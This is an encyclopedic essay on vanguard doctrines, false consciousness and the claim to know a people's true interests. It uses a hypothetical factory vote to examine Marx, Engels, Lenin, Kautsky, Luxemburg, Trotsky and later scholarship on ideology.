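# Vanguard Doctrines, False Consciousness and the Claim to Know the People's True Interests

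## What the claim to know a people's true interests says

Vanguard doctrines are political theories according to which an organised minority understands a larger group's situation and interests before the group does, and should therefore lead it. The best-known examples come from twentieth-century Marxist parties, which claimed to speak for the working class, though religious and nationalist movements have held versions of the idea. When the group disagrees with a leader who accepts such a doctrine, he can reply that its members would want something else if they saw their position clearly. Some parties have used that reply to justify governing without the group's consent.

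In a hypothetical factory with 1,000 workers, the owner offers a 4 per cent pay rise. The workers vote, with 700 accepting the offer and 300 wanting to hold out for more. A party with members in the plant then announces that the workers voted under an illusion, and that without it they would have voted to take over the plant and run it themselves. A takeover was not on the ballot, and even the 300 who voted against the offer had not asked for one.

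The workers' *expressed will* is what they say they want, whether through a vote, as here, or through a petition, a strike or an answer to a question. Their *true interests* are what would be good for them, or what they would want under better conditions, whether or not they want it now. (These can differ, since a well-informed person may still want what is bad for her.) *Ideology*, in the critical sense used here, is a defective body of beliefs and attitudes that helps to keep an unjust order in place. Suppose most of the workers believe that only people born to property can manage a factory. The belief is ideological if it is false, the arrangement is unjust, and the owner's position is safer because people hold it. A worker who misreads the offer as 6 per cent also has a false belief, but it is an ordinary mistake and not ideology.

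*False consciousness*, a phrase Friedrich Engels used late in life, here means that ideology has distorted people's beliefs or wants, so that they misjudge their situation or interests. The party in the example is a *vanguard* because it claims to understand the workers' interests before they do and to lead them on that basis. It *overrides* the workers if it acts against their vote on the grounds that the vote does not match their true interests, for instance by seizing the plant in their name and forbidding anyone to sign the wage agreement. Handing out leaflets against the offer or calling for a second ballot does not override them.

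### The four-step argument

The party's case for seizing the plant has four steps:

1. The workers voted as they did because ideology had distorted their beliefs or wants.
2. The workers have true interests, and these differ from what they voted for.
3. The party knows what those interests are.
4. The party may therefore act against the vote.

A person can accept any of the first three and refuse the next. Showing that a decision came from a distorted belief does not show that the decision was wrong. A worker who has heard since childhood that owners are wiser than workers may vote yes out of deference. Her reason is bad, but the offer may still be the best she could get if the firm is close to bankruptcy and a takeover would leave the workers with its debts. There may also be no single thing that the workers would have wanted without the illusion. Some might have voted for a takeover, others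 for a long strike and others for the same 4 per cent, but the party has to assume that all 1,000 would have agreed.

Even if the workers' vote did miss their true interests, the party may not know what those interests are, since it is often easier to see that someone is wrong than to see what would be right. A rival party might agree that the workers are under an illusion but propose a different remedy, such as having the state take over the plant. The two parties cannot both be right about the remedy, and their agreement about the illusion doesn't help us choose between them. Their members also grew up in the same society as the workers and read the same newspapers, so they may share their illusions. And a party that runs a factory has jobs to hand out, which gives its members a self-interested reason to conclude that the workers need the party.

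Even if the party knows everything it claims to know, it still needs the moral premise that whoever knows a group's interests better than the group does may act on them against its will. Even when a doctor is certain that a patient will die without an operation, most people think she may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Evidence about illusions or interests cannot establish the party's premise, which philosophers from Jean-Jacques Rousseau to Isaiah Berlin have disputed as a question about freedom. At the factory, someone who rejects the premise can still publish the firm's accounts, argue in the canteen, and ask for a new ballot with the takeover on it. So a person can consistently believe that false consciousness is common and reject party rule altogether.

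The number of steps also matters. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). She should therefore consider the whole claim more likely false than true, even though she finds each step likely. This is easy to forget because evidence that people hold false beliefs about their society is usually the easiest part to collect, and a lot of it can look like support for the conclusion.

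### Claims that resemble it

The party claims to know what the workers would want in place of what they do want. This differs from the advice of experts, who often tell people that they have chosen badly. An accountant hired by the workers' union, for example, might report that prices will rise by 6 per cent this year and that an offer of 4 per cent will leave everyone poorer. She assumes that the workers want to be better off and tells them that the offer will not achieve it. They can check her figures, hire someone else or ignore her.

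The line between means and ends is less clear than this suggests. The party could reply that the workers already want security, that only ownership gives security, and that a takeover is therefore a means to an end they have chosen. But the party is then making a forecast, and it should give the workers evidence that people who run their own plants are more secure than people on wage contracts. It also loses its special reason for acting against the vote, just as the accountant may not sign or tear up the agreement on the workers' behalf even if she is right about inflation.

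A minority may also resist a majority to protect other people. Suppose the owner can afford the rise only by releasing solvent into a river that supplies a downstream village's drinking water, and the 300 who voted no block the outflow pipe. They are defying 700 of their fellow workers, perhaps rightly, but their reason is the villagers' health. They need no theory about what the 700 really want, and the 700 may have understood their own interests perfectly well. In real disputes, protecting outsiders and protecting the majority from itself often occur together as reasons, because a majority that harms outsiders may also be harming itself. A government that overrules the majority can then appeal to whichever reason sounds better. Even a good reason to protect outsiders does not settle whether anyone may overrule the majority for its own sake.

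Finally, elected representatives sometimes do things that their electors would have voted down. A negotiator elected by the workers might agree to a shift pattern that most of them dislike. They chose her to use her own judgement, and they can replace her at the next election. The workers did not give the party in the example that mandate, and they cannot vote it out. The negotiator would be making the party's claim if she cancelled the election because she was sure that the workers, in their present state of mind, would choose badly.

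### Marx and Engels on who knows and who acts

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels supplied much of the vocabulary that later parties used to make the claim. They sorted people into classes by what they own and how they make a living, regardless of their opinions. A note that Engels added in 1888 to their *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (February 1848) defines the bourgeoisie as the class of modern capitalists, who own the means of production and employ wage labour. It defines the proletariat as the class of wage labourers, who own no means of production and must sell their labour power to live. All 1,000 people in the factory are proletarians by this definition, including any who admire the owner.

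On this view, a class's interest follows from its position. In *The Holy Family* (1845), Marx set aside what any single proletarian "or even the whole proletariat, at the moment regards as its aim" and asked what the class is and what its situation will compel it to do. By this reasoning, the factory workers have an interest in ending a system in which they must sell their labour to an owner, however they vote on 4 per cent.

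Three years later, in the Communist Manifesto, Marx and Engels wrote that communists have no interests separate from those of the proletariat as a whole and set up no principles of their own by which to mould its movement. But they claimed that communists have a theoretical advantage over the mass of proletarians, because they understand the movement's "line of march", its conditions and its final outcome. They attributed some of this understanding to bourgeois ideologists who had grasped the historical movement as a whole and gone over to the workers, as Marx and Engels themselves had. They also wrote that the ruling ideas of each age have always been those of its ruling class.

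Marx and Engels already supply most of the four-step argument in outline. Their remark about ruling ideas suggests how workers might come to hold beliefs that serve their employers, their doctrine of class gives workers interests that do not depend on their opinions, and the line-of-march passage credits a minority with superior insight. The permission to override is missing, because they described the proletarian movement as an independent movement of the immense majority, in that majority's interest, and gave communists the task of pushing the other working-class parties forward. Their claim to know where the movement was heading also differs somewhat from a claim to know people's true interests. It is a prediction about history, and a reader who accepts it could still ask whether the outcome is good for the people who live under it.

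They took the opposite position on who should act. The International Workingmen's Association's *General Rules, October 1864*, part of a programme that Marx drew up for a new federation of workers' societies, begins by declaring that the working classes must conquer their own emancipation. The Association kept that sentence in its 1871 rules and organised itself accordingly. The rules left it to delegates from the branches to proclaim the common aspirations of the working class at a yearly meeting, where they would also elect a General Council of working men. Two-thirds of the delegates present could revise the rules.

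Marx and Engels were still defending the principle in 1879, when three German socialists proposed to turn their party from revolution to reform. In a circular letter to the party's leaders, published in part as *Strategy and Tactics of the Class Struggle*, Marx and Engels refused to work with people who held that the workers were "too ignorant to emancipate themselves" and had to be freed from the top down by philanthropic members of the middle classes. Their position plainly rejects the party's conduct in the factory example. Yet in the same letter they demanded that recruits from other classes give up their old prejudices and adopt the proletarian viewpoint, and they wanted to keep those who didn't out of the leadership. This requires someone to decide what the proletarian viewpoint is, and they did not propose settling that by a vote.

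The principle of self-emancipation and the claim to know the line of march conflict when workers have not come to want what the communists expect, as at the factory. If the principle takes priority, the vote of 700 to 300 settles the matter, and the communists in the plant can only argue and wait for another chance. If class interest takes priority, the vote reflects a passing opinion, and what the people who understand the line of march know matters more than the result. Marx put both ideas in a single paragraph in 1845, writing that the proletariat "can and must emancipate itself" shortly before dismissing what it currently regarded as its aim. He saw no tension between them because he thought workers were coming to see their aim as he did, and he added that a large part of the English and French proletariat was already conscious of its task.

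A forecast that the workers would learn thus connected the two ideas. In his 1888 preface to the *Manifesto*, Engels recalled that Marx had trusted entirely to the workers' intellectual development, which was bound to come from acting together and discussing what they did. Defeats would teach them even more than victories. Engels thought events had proved Marx right, because rival socialist schools in France and Germany were dying out. He also cited the president of the conservative English trade unions, who had said at Swansea in 1887 that continental socialism no longer held any terror for them. This is weak support, since people can stop fearing a doctrine without adopting it. Engels was less cheerful in private, complaining in a letter of December 1889 that bourgeois respectability had grown into the bones of the English workers (quoted in Elliott 1965, *Lenin, Rosa Luxemburg and the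 Dilemma of the Non-Revolutionary Proletariat*). The forecast also had no date, so no vote or series of votes could count as its failure.

Elliott argues that neither Marx nor Engels ever realised that the proletariat might reject its historical role, and that they therefore left their followers no strategy for that case. The letter of 1889 suggests that Engels at least noticed the difficulty, but Elliott is right that they left no strategy for it. Their guidance was scattered, and some of it favoured small groups. Marx approved of the elitist party model of Young Russia, a revolutionary circle of the early 1860s. Engels wrote in 1885 that if a small conspiracy ever had some justification for trying to overturn a whole society, it was in Petersburg. Both remarks were about Russia, where the Tsar allowed no parliament or free press through which a majority could have made itself heard, so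 they can hardly be read as a general theory of the party.

Other readers emphasize self-emancipation. In *The Principle of Self-Emancipation in Marx and Engels*, Draper (1971) argues that the key word in "proletarian revolution" is "proletarian", because what matters most is which class makes the revolution. Schwartz, in *Socialism as Self-Emancipation*, a review of Draper's work, reports Draper's view that most of Marx's followers either missed this message or rejected it. Draper has the stronger argument about authority, because the declarations of 1864 and 1879 are explicit and no comparably general statement contradicts them. But a later party leader who wanted textual support for a claim to superior knowledge could quote the line-of-march passage verbatim. The passage gives no guidance on what he should do when workers voted against what he took to be their interests, and by 1904 Lenin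 and Rosa Luxemburg were quarrelling over that question.

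## The vanguard party and consciousness brought from outside

Engels had expected workers to learn their interests from strikes, defeats and discussion. By 1900 this forecast looked weak. England had the most developed capitalism in the world but few socialists, and critics inside the socialist parties used the example against Marx. Vladimir Lenin, a Russian Marxist in exile, based a theory of the party on the gap between what workers had learned and what Marx had expected. In a 1902 pamphlet, he argued that workers who fought only their employers would not arrive at socialism, so organised socialists had to bring it to them.

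### Vanguard, conspiracy and mass party

A vanguard party claims to know a class's interests before the class does, and it tries to persuade the class to share its view. Its members, who share a theory and a discipline, need the class to agree with them eventually because they expect it to make the revolution.

Louis-Auguste Blanqui, a French revolutionary, saw no need to wait for that agreement. In May 1839 he and several hundred armed members of a secret society seized public buildings in Paris and called on the people to join them. Few did, and troops put down the rising within two days. In an 1874 article on Blanqui's followers, Engels wrote that Blanqui expected a small, well-organised minority to carry the mass of the people along after a few early successes. Engels added that a dictatorship would have to follow, held by the few who had carried out the rising rather than by the whole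 class. Blanqui's plan depended on surprise, which gave the conspirators a reason not to explain themselves beforehand, whereas explaining itself is a vanguard party's main task.

An ordinary mass party recruits openly, and its members vote on its programme and its leaders. It can lead without claiming to understand its supporters better than they understand themselves. But a party can be both a mass party and a vanguard. The German Social Democratic Party, which Lenin admired, had a mass membership, and its leaders believed that Marx had given them a science of society. Its chief theorist, Karl Kautsky, favoured a "party of the whole class", but as Bolshevik Tendency's *Kautskyism and the Origins of Russian Social Democracy* (2021) points out, he never meant to recruit every worker. He expected activists to remain a minority and wanted everyone who claimed to be a socialist to share one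 organisation.

### Lenin's argument

Lenin wrote *What Is To Be Done?* against the Economists, Russian Marxists who wanted to focus on wages and working conditions and let politics follow. The first editorial in their newspaper, *Rabochaya Mysl*, announced that workers were at last taking their fate out of the leaders' hands, and rated strike funds above a hundred other organisations. If the Economists were right, educated socialists had little to offer except help with strikes.

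Russian workers had rioted and smashed machines in earlier decades, but in the strikes of the 1890s they made definite demands, chose their moment and discussed what had happened elsewhere. Lenin counted this as progress and described spontaneous action as consciousness "in an embryonic form", but the strikers were still fighting particular employers. He claimed that the working class, "exclusively by its own effort", can develop only trade-union consciousness, by which he meant the conviction that workers must combine in unions, fight employers and press the government for labour laws. In the factory example, the 300 workers who voted against the 4 per cent offer have trade-union consciousness. They want more money and may want a law on working hours too, but none of this commits them to ending wage labour.

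He went on to say that educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, had developed socialist theory from philosophy, history and economics. In Russia, it had developed among intellectuals, independently of the strikes. Workers could therefore get it only "from without".

Lenin quoted almost a page by Kautsky, the most respected Marxist theorist of the day, in support. Kautsky was criticising a new draft programme for the Austrian party, which stated that as capitalism enlarges the proletariat, the proletariat becomes conscious that socialism is possible and necessary. He called this "absolutely untrue". He argued that socialism and the class struggle both grow out of capitalism, but arise side by side, and neither produces the other. Socialist consciousness, in his view, requires "profound scientific knowledge", and workers can create neither modern economics nor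 modern technology. Individual bourgeois intellectuals had conceived socialism and passed it to the more intellectually developed workers, who carried it into the class struggle where conditions allowed. Socialist consciousness was therefore "something introduced into the proletarian class struggle from without". Kautsky added that the party's old programme gave it the task of making workers conscious of their position, which would be pointless if they became conscious of it unaided.

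Draper (1990), in *The Myth of Lenin's "Concept of The Party"*, objects that people who cite this passage confuse the claim that intellectuals started the socialist movement with the claim that they should run a workers' party now. The second does not follow from the first. The objection is sound, and it applies to knowledge as well as leadership, because someone who did not invent a theory can still learn it, test it and reject it.

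Lenin went further than Kautsky's passage, arguing that people in a class-divided society can choose only between bourgeois and socialist ideology, because no third kind exists. He used "ideology" for any class's ideas, including his own side's, and not only for defective ones. Anyone who plays down socialist ideology therefore strengthens the bourgeois kind, whether he means to or not. If socialists let the workers' movement drift, it would come under bourgeois influence, so their task was "to combat spontaneity". The movement would drift that way, he thought, because bourgeois ideology was far older and more fully developed, and its supporters had far more means of spreading it. Socialists could overcome this disadvantage, as they had in Berlin, but winning the city's workers from the liberal Progressive party had taken many years of struggle.

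Lenin gave little evidence for the claim about trade-union consciousness. He appealed to "the history of all countries" without examining it, and by 1902 socialists had been agitating in most countries that had a labour movement, so it was hard to find workers who had relied on their own efforts alone. Mayer (1997), in *Plekhanov, Lenin and Working-Class Consciousness*, describes a Russian case that counts against the claim, taken from the writings of Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism. In the 1870s the Northern Union of Russian Workers put political demands in its programme before the revolutionary intellectuals had put any in theirs, and the intellectuals advised the workers to stick to economic struggle.

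In a footnote, Lenin acknowledged that workers had helped create socialist theory, naming the printer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and the tailor Wilhelm Weitling. But he said they had done so "not as workers, but as socialist theoreticians". By this reasoning, no worker could be a counterexample to his claim that socialist consciousness came from outside the working class, because any worker who developed socialist ideas would be reclassified as a theoretician.

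### What "without" meant

Lenin explained what he meant by "from without" in the chapter after the one that quotes Kautsky. Political consciousness comes to workers "only from outside the economic struggle", he wrote, meaning from outside the relations between workers and employers. A worker meets the owner and the foremen at the factory, but she does not learn there how the government treats peasants or religious minorities, or which classes would support it in a crisis. Lenin thought she needed to know such things to understand her own position, so socialists had to "go among all classes of the population" to gather political knowledge for the workers. Critics have often taken "from without" to mean "by middle-class intellectuals", and the chapter that quotes Kautsky gives them some reason to, but a metalworker who read the illegal press could pass on this knowledge as well as a professor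 could.

Lenin thus used one phrase to make two claims. The modest one is that factory life teaches people too little about the rest of society, which many workers would accept about themselves. The other is that workers cannot work out socialism by their own efforts. This is a much stronger claim, and the evidence for the modest one does not establish it.

In the same chapter he used the word "vanguard" for the working class itself, which was to lead the liberals, students and other opponents of the Tsar in a fight for democracy. Later communists largely dropped this usage. He also warned socialists that they could not become a vanguard just by calling themselves one. They had to act so that the other groups would "recognise" and be "obliged to admit" that they were marching in front. The party in the factory example would not pass this test while 700 of the 1,000 workers ignored it.

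Lenin's plan of organisation was a response to the police. Socialists had no freedom of assembly, and in December 1895 gendarmes had seized the first issue of the St Petersburg socialists' newspaper before it reached the press. Molyneux argues in *Marxism & the Party* that a broad party on the German model was impossible under these conditions, and that a smaller organisation was safer against the Tsar's police. Lenin wanted a secret core of professional revolutionaries. In a passage that Alpha History reprints, he surrounded this core with trade unions, reading circles and other groups that could be "as loose and as public as possible".

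According to Draper, Lenin used "professional revolutionary" to mean an activist who gave the movement most of his spare time while earning a living elsewhere. That definition is too mild, because Lenin wanted the party, in the same pamphlet, to support gifted worker-agitators so that they would not have to spend eleven hours a day in a factory. But this demand also undermines the idea that he reserved the party's core for intellectuals.

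### Did Lenin distrust the workers?

For decades most Western historians thought that he did. D'Amato (2008) disagrees with them in *The myth of Lenin's elitism*, where he quotes the verdict that in 1902 Lenin gave up orthodox Marxism and identified himself "as a Jacobin or a Blanquist". Mayer states the case more carefully. He reads Lenin as believing that workers were spontaneously bourgeois and that only an enlightened outside agent could change them, and he finds "obvious authoritarian implications" in this. Lenin certainly wrote sentences that fit this reading, including one that equates trade unionism with "the ideological enslavement of the workers by the bourgeoisie".

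The historian Lars Lih attacked this reading in *Lenin Rediscovered* (2006), a long commentary on the pamphlet. He argued that Lenin had a romantic confidence in workers, expected them to respond as soon as socialists reached them with the message, and wanted to build in Russia what the German Social Democrats had already built. According to Workers' Liberty, Lih also held that Lenin's intended readers would have found the "from outside" idea uncontroversial and that Lenin used it only to win an argument. In a later talk, published in the Weekly Worker as *VI Lenin and the influence of Kautsky*, Lih said he had collected every reference he could find in Lenin's works to Kautsky's writings up to 1909, and that they were almost entirely favourable. This is good evidence that Lenin considered himself Kautsky's follower, though a follower of Kautsky could still hold a low opinion of what workers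 achieve alone.

Draper emphasises the footnotes. In one, Lenin agreed that the working class "spontaneously gravitates towards socialism", because socialist theory explains workers' misery better than any other and so they absorb it easily. Lenin added that bourgeois ideology nevertheless imposes itself on them even more. In another, he complained that only "a few (bad) intellectuals" thought simple reading about factory conditions was enough for workers, who themselves read everything written for the intelligentsia. Draper overstates his case when he claims that the theory that workers cannot reach socialism by themselves appears nowhere else in Lenin's writings. Mayer finds the argument in manuscripts of late 1899, and Dauvé, in *The Renegade Kautsky and his Disciple Lenin*, finds Lenin returning to Kautsky's themes in 1913.

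Shandro (1995), in *Consciousness from without*, defends the idea that consciousness is brought to workers from outside. He argues that it is compatible with the working class emancipating itself, and that Marxists need it to understand their own place in the class struggle and to learn from what workers do. This may explain why a socialist who rejects top-down rule could accept the idea. Whether the party learns from workers in practice depends on how it treats them when they disagree with it.

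Mayer's account of Lenin's sources bears on the same dispute. Most scholars, following the historian Neil Harding, thought that Lenin took the argument from Plekhanov and was restating Russian Marxist orthodoxy. Mayer read Plekhanov's writings up to November 1903 and concluded that Lenin had not taken it from him. Plekhanov thought that educated socialists could speed up the growth of workers' consciousness, but that it would grow without them. In 1889 he wrote that even if the intelligentsia gave no help, the working class would come to understand its tasks and produce its own leaders. Mayer traces Lenin's view instead to Kautsky's commentary on the German party's Erfurt Programme (1892), in which Kautsky credited Marx with fusing socialism and the workers' movement, which had previously been separate. Lih relies on the same book, but takes it as evidence of Lenin's confidence in the workers.

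Lenin's colleagues seem to have noticed the difference. In a draft of the party programme from January 1902, Plekhanov wrote that as workers' discontent grows, so does their awareness that they must free themselves by their own efforts. Lenin objected in his notes that this awareness "must be introduced by us". Plekhanov later recalled telling him that the draft of *What Is To Be Done?* contained many theoretical errors, and letters that their fellow editor Pavel Akselrod wrote that spring support this account. Lenin published the pamphlet with few changes. In the *Preface to the Collection Twelve Years* (1907), he maintained that his disputes with Plekhanov over the programme had concerned other points, but his own notes, which Mayer quotes, are evidence against this.

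Lih and Draper are right, then, that Lenin expected workers to take to socialism readily. He thought the obstacle was the strength of the other side's propaganda, and he opened the chapter on spontaneity by saying that the movement's strength lay in the awakening masses and its weakness in its leaders. But Mayer is right that Lenin made workers dependent on the party in a way Plekhanov did not. Plekhanov thought that if the party stood aside, workers would reach socialism later, whereas Lenin thought they would not reach it at all. A party that accepts Lenin's view has a far stronger reason to believe that nothing may remove it, even if its members think highly of workers.

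### The objections of 1904

The Russian party split at its second congress in August 1903. Lenin's supporters, who had won control of the party's leading bodies, became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and their opponents as Mensheviks. Lenin defended his side in a pamphlet, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*. Two Marxists who also wanted revolution replied that his methods would defeat it.

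Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish socialist active in the German party, criticised Lenin's plan in *Organisational Questions of Russian Social Democracy* (1904). She agreed that the scattered Russian groups needed a common centre, but argued that his plan would make the central committee the only thinking part of the party and reduce everyone else to carrying out its decisions. She pointed to the St Petersburg strikes of 1896 and the Rostov strike of 1902, in which workers, not committees, had devised new methods of struggle. In her experience, leaders more often held such movements back. She concluded that the errors of a truly revolutionary workers' movement are historically worth more than the infallibility of the best central committee.

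Her argument challenges the claim to know the workers' interests, the third of the four steps. If a class learns how to fight, and partly what to fight for, by fighting, then nobody can know these things in advance, and a committee that prevents mistakes also prevents the learning. Lenin could reply that under the Tsar a mistake might send every experienced organiser in a city to Siberia and leave nobody to learn from it. Defeated strikers may also learn resignation. And Luxemburg wrote of the errors of a *truly revolutionary* movement, so she too had a standard for what workers should want, and the 700 who accept the 4 per cent might not meet it.

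Leon Trotsky, then twenty-four and close to the Mensheviks, described how the party's leaders might come to replace the class. In *Our Political Tasks* (1904) he distinguished educating workers to put pressure on the state themselves from thinking on their behalf, which is quicker and will tempt a small organisation of specialists. The same habit would then spread inside the party, where the organisation would substitute itself for the party as a whole, the central committee for the organisation, and finally a dictator for the central committee. Later writers call this *substitutionism*. Each step has the same justification, that a better-informed few can act for a less-informed many, so someone who accepts it between party and class has trouble rejecting it between leader and committee.

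Trotsky's sequence is a tendency that members can stop at any stage if they can vote their leaders out. Whether they could do so in Lenin's party depended on how long the party kept its rules for operating underground.

Lenin had already answered some of this at the congress. He said that Trotsky had misunderstood him, since *What Is To Be Done?* proposed many kinds of organisation, from the most secret to the broad and loose. When accused of ignoring workers' share in forming socialist ideas, he replied that he had repeatedly called the shortage of worker-leaders the movement's greatest deficiency. He explained the pamphlet's tone by saying that the Economists had gone to one extreme and "somebody had to pull in the other direction".

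The German journal that had printed Luxemburg's article refused to publish Lenin's reply, which consisted largely of denials that Draper quotes at length. Lenin denied wanting the central committee to be the party's only active nucleus, or defending one system of organisation against another. He wrote that the quarrel was mainly about whether the party's central bodies should represent the majority at its congress. That is a fair democratic point against the Mensheviks, but it does not answer Luxemburg's argument about error.

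When the revolution of 1905 briefly won freedom of assembly and of the press, Lenin called for elections throughout the party. He had recently suggested eight workers for every two intellectuals on its committees, but now he wanted several hundred workers for each intellectual in the new party organisations. He also described the working class as "instinctively, spontaneously Social-Democratic". Draper treats this as proof that the plan of 1902 was designed for working under a police state. The evidence for this is strong as far as organisation goes, because Lenin would have had no reason to give up secrecy and appointment from above so quickly if he had valued them for their own sake.

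In the 1907 preface, Lenin told readers to treat *What Is To Be Done?* only as a correction of Economist distortions. He conceded that some of his expressions had not been "quite adroitly or precisely formulated". He compared critics who said he had exaggerated the need for professional revolutionaries to people who reproach Japan, after its victory over Russia, for having overestimated the Russian army. Draper thinks Lenin could have refuted the usual reading more tellingly only by burning every existing copy. But Lenin took back very little. He declared that the idea of an organisation of professional revolutionaries had won a complete victory, and he dismissed Plekhanov's criticism about spontaneity as quibbling.

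### What the doctrine permits

Lenin's 1902 pamphlet supplies most of the first three steps of the case for override. He argues that bourgeois ideology distorts what workers want, that workers have an interest in abolishing a system they now only bargain with, and that Marxists know this through a science few workers have had the chance to study. (Georg Lukács gave the party's claim to knowledge a philosophical basis in the 1920s.) Lenin did not supply the fourth step. He recommended publishing newspapers, agitating, exposing abuses and training workers as leaders. A party that followed the pamphlet at the factory would campaign against the 4 per cent offer, hide its organisers from the police and recruit the ablest of the 300. Nothing in the pamphlet would entitle it to seize the plant and cancel the agreement.

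The political theorist John Plamenatz, a critic of what the Bolsheviks did later, reached a similar judgement. In a passage that Draper quotes, he found nothing specifically undemocratic in the pamphlet, and denied that Lenin then intended the party to bully workers or to govern Russia in their name without consulting them. By 1907 Lenin had decided that trade unions should align as closely as possible with the party, but he wanted to achieve this by persistent propaganda and "without expelling from the trade unions those of a different opinion".

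However, Lenin never said what the party should do if it had reached the workers, explained itself fully, and lost the vote. He had little reason to in 1902, since Russia held no national elections. The claim that there are only two ideologies makes the omission more dangerous. If every departure from socialism strengthens the employers, a socialist can blame their influence for a lost vote, or for a rival socialist party's proposal of a different remedy. He never has to treat the result as evidence that he was wrong. While he has only a newspaper, he can do little except keep arguing. If he controls a government, a theory about where socialist ideas come from still does not explain why workers' votes should not bind him.

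At the 1903 congress, Plekhanov told delegates that the success of the revolution was the highest law, and that if the people elected a bad parliament, revolutionaries should try to disperse it within two weeks. His argument did not depend on Lenin's view that workers needed outside help to reach socialism, since Plekhanov had always maintained that they would reach it on their own.

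## False consciousness and why people accept what harms them

A socialist who blames a lost vote on the employers' influence relies on step one of the argument, the claim that ideology has distorted what people want. To support that claim, he must identify the ideological beliefs and show that they led people to vote as they did. Showing that people voted for something he dislikes is not enough. Marxists usually call this distortion false consciousness, although Engels was writing about intellectuals when he used the phrase.

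### Engels's letter

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a private letter of 14 July 1893 thanking the German socialist historian for a book. Engels admitted that he and Marx had focused so much on deriving political and legal ideas from economic facts that they had neglected how such ideas come about. Ideology, he wrote, is a process that "the so-called thinker" carries out consciously, "but with a false consciousness". The thinker does not know the real motives that drive him, so he imagines others. He traces his ideas to earlier ideas and never looks for a cause outside thought.

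Engels took his examples from the history of theology, philosophy and economics. Historians of philosophy describe Hegel as overcoming Kant, as if only argument were involved. Economists treat Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who wanted the state to manage trade, as the discovery of a timeless truth, whereas Engels thought it reflected changed economic facts. If the economists were right, he joked, Richard the Lionheart could have spared Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade. The thinkers in these examples don't misjudge their own interests, and may serve them very well, but they are mistaken about why they hold their beliefs. The letter has no example like the factory worker who votes for 4 per cent because she thinks owners are wiser than workers.

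According to McCarney's *Ideology and False Consciousness* (2005), Marx never used the phrase "false consciousness", and its only textual warrant is a letter by Engels. In *The Real World of Ideology* (1980), McCarney had argued that ideology, for Marx and Lenin, was simply thought that serves a class's interests. He blamed later Marxists for turning it into a theory of error, partly through a "fetishized use" of Engels's remark, after revolutions in western Europe had failed and theorists had lost touch with working-class politics. A party that tells workers they suffer from false consciousness therefore needs its own evidence, because Marx provides little, though a phrase can be useful even if its author meant something else by it.

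Marx did leave three undeveloped ideas, according to Baumann (2025) in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*. They are that people's social position shapes their thinking, that the ideas of the ruling class are the ruling ideas of the age, and that each new ruling class presents its own interest as everyone's. To do this well, its members have to believe it themselves, and Marx and Engels wrote of the "illusion" of this class about itself. So here too the people under the illusion are the powerful. This doesn't explain why workers would misjudge their interests unless the rulers' ideas also pass to the ruled. Baumann remarks that an absolute monarch may have power over his court musicians without ruling them musically, and he finds no argument in Marx that the ruled take on their rulers' ideas.

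### What is wrong with an ideological belief

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three grounds for criticising a set of beliefs and attitudes as ideological, which Buchanan and Levinson (2025) summarise in *Theories of Ideology* as epistemic, functional and genetic. An epistemic criticism concerns what people claim and how well they can support it. If the factory workers think that only people born to property can manage a plant, a profitable plant run by former weavers is evidence against them. A functional criticism concerns a belief's effects. The belief that a woman's place is in the home keeps many women out of paid work and dependent on men who earn. A genetic criticism concerns where a belief came from. A foreman may think the owner's profits are fair because he would otherwise have to admit that he helps to cheat his friends, and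 he could hardly keep that motive once he acknowledged it. Engels's letter describes this last kind of defect.

Critics often infer that a belief is false because it benefits the powerful, but that doesn't follow. Suppose workers believe that the owner could replace all of them within a week. This belief suits the owner because it discourages strikes, but if the town is full of unemployed machinists, it is also true, and a sensible worker should take it into account. A party that called the belief ideological merely because it helps the owner could dismiss any inconvenient fact in the same way. Geuss, in a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), says that critical theorists see themselves as criticising ideology for being false, "a form of delusion", and not for being nasty or immoral. A belief's usefulness to rulers is a reason to check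 whether it is true, and it may turn out to be.

Rosen (2000), in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, likewise agrees that a dubious motive for holding an idea can never disprove it. He adds that we may reasonably distrust an idea we hold only because it cheers us up, when neither logic nor evidence settles the matter. He also imagines a people without scientific astronomy who believe that the earth circles the sun because, to them, the sun stands for the king and the earth for his subjects. Their belief could count as ideological even though it is true.

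Most of the mistakes Marx attacked were about means, according to *How Are Ideologies False* (2025), which reconstructs his concept. The paper distinguishes people's intrinsic interests, such as food, shelter and leisure, from their extrinsic interests, which are the arrangements that would actually secure those things. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that relief for the poor would only increase their numbers and leave them worse off. He did not deny that the poor were miserable, but he told them their misery was unavoidable, which Marx thought was false. According to Marx, the peasants and urban workers in the French Revolution knew they were badly off under the monarchy, but they wrongly expected political liberties to free them when only people with money and education could make much use of those liberties.

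On this reading a party can test step one, because the dispute is about causes. It can compare wages and job security in different kinds of firm and show the workers the results. The party can also be wrong. The paper concedes that Marx himself made such a mistake when he thought that technical progress was close to its peak and that capitalism had therefore almost finished its useful work. A weaver in 1850 who expected capitalism to keep raising output for generations would have been better informed on that point than Marx was.

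Mistakes about ends are harder to establish. The paper attributes to Marx the view that human beings need to make things for their own sake, beyond what survival requires, and that people worn down by wage labour may not realise it. A survey of their factual beliefs could not settle whether they have this need regardless of what they say, because the answer depends on a theory of true interests.

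### Why a majority puts up with a minority

People turned to the theory of ideology because it seemed to explain why the majority submit to mistreatment by a few rulers and owners whom they could apparently overwhelm. Rosen quotes the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who thought we need to explain why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't strike, rather than why some do. According to the theory, the majority accept the minority's rule as legitimate or unavoidable because they hold false beliefs about it.

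Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the appeal of this answer to the principle that Marx wrote into the rules of the International in 1864. If workers can free themselves, and only they can, then it is hard to explain why they are not already free without supposing that they somehow choose their condition, and ignorance would explain that choice. A radical pamphlet of 1832, which Roberts quotes, asked whether any power could have reduced the people to their present state "if the people had understood their true interests". Roberts calls the standard modern version of the theory "worthless", both as an account of social power and as a help to those struggling against it. He counts at least eight earlier attacks on it and thinks it keeps coming back because its critics treated it as a theory of social stability and offered nothing to readers who wanted to know how people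 in subjection could free themselves.

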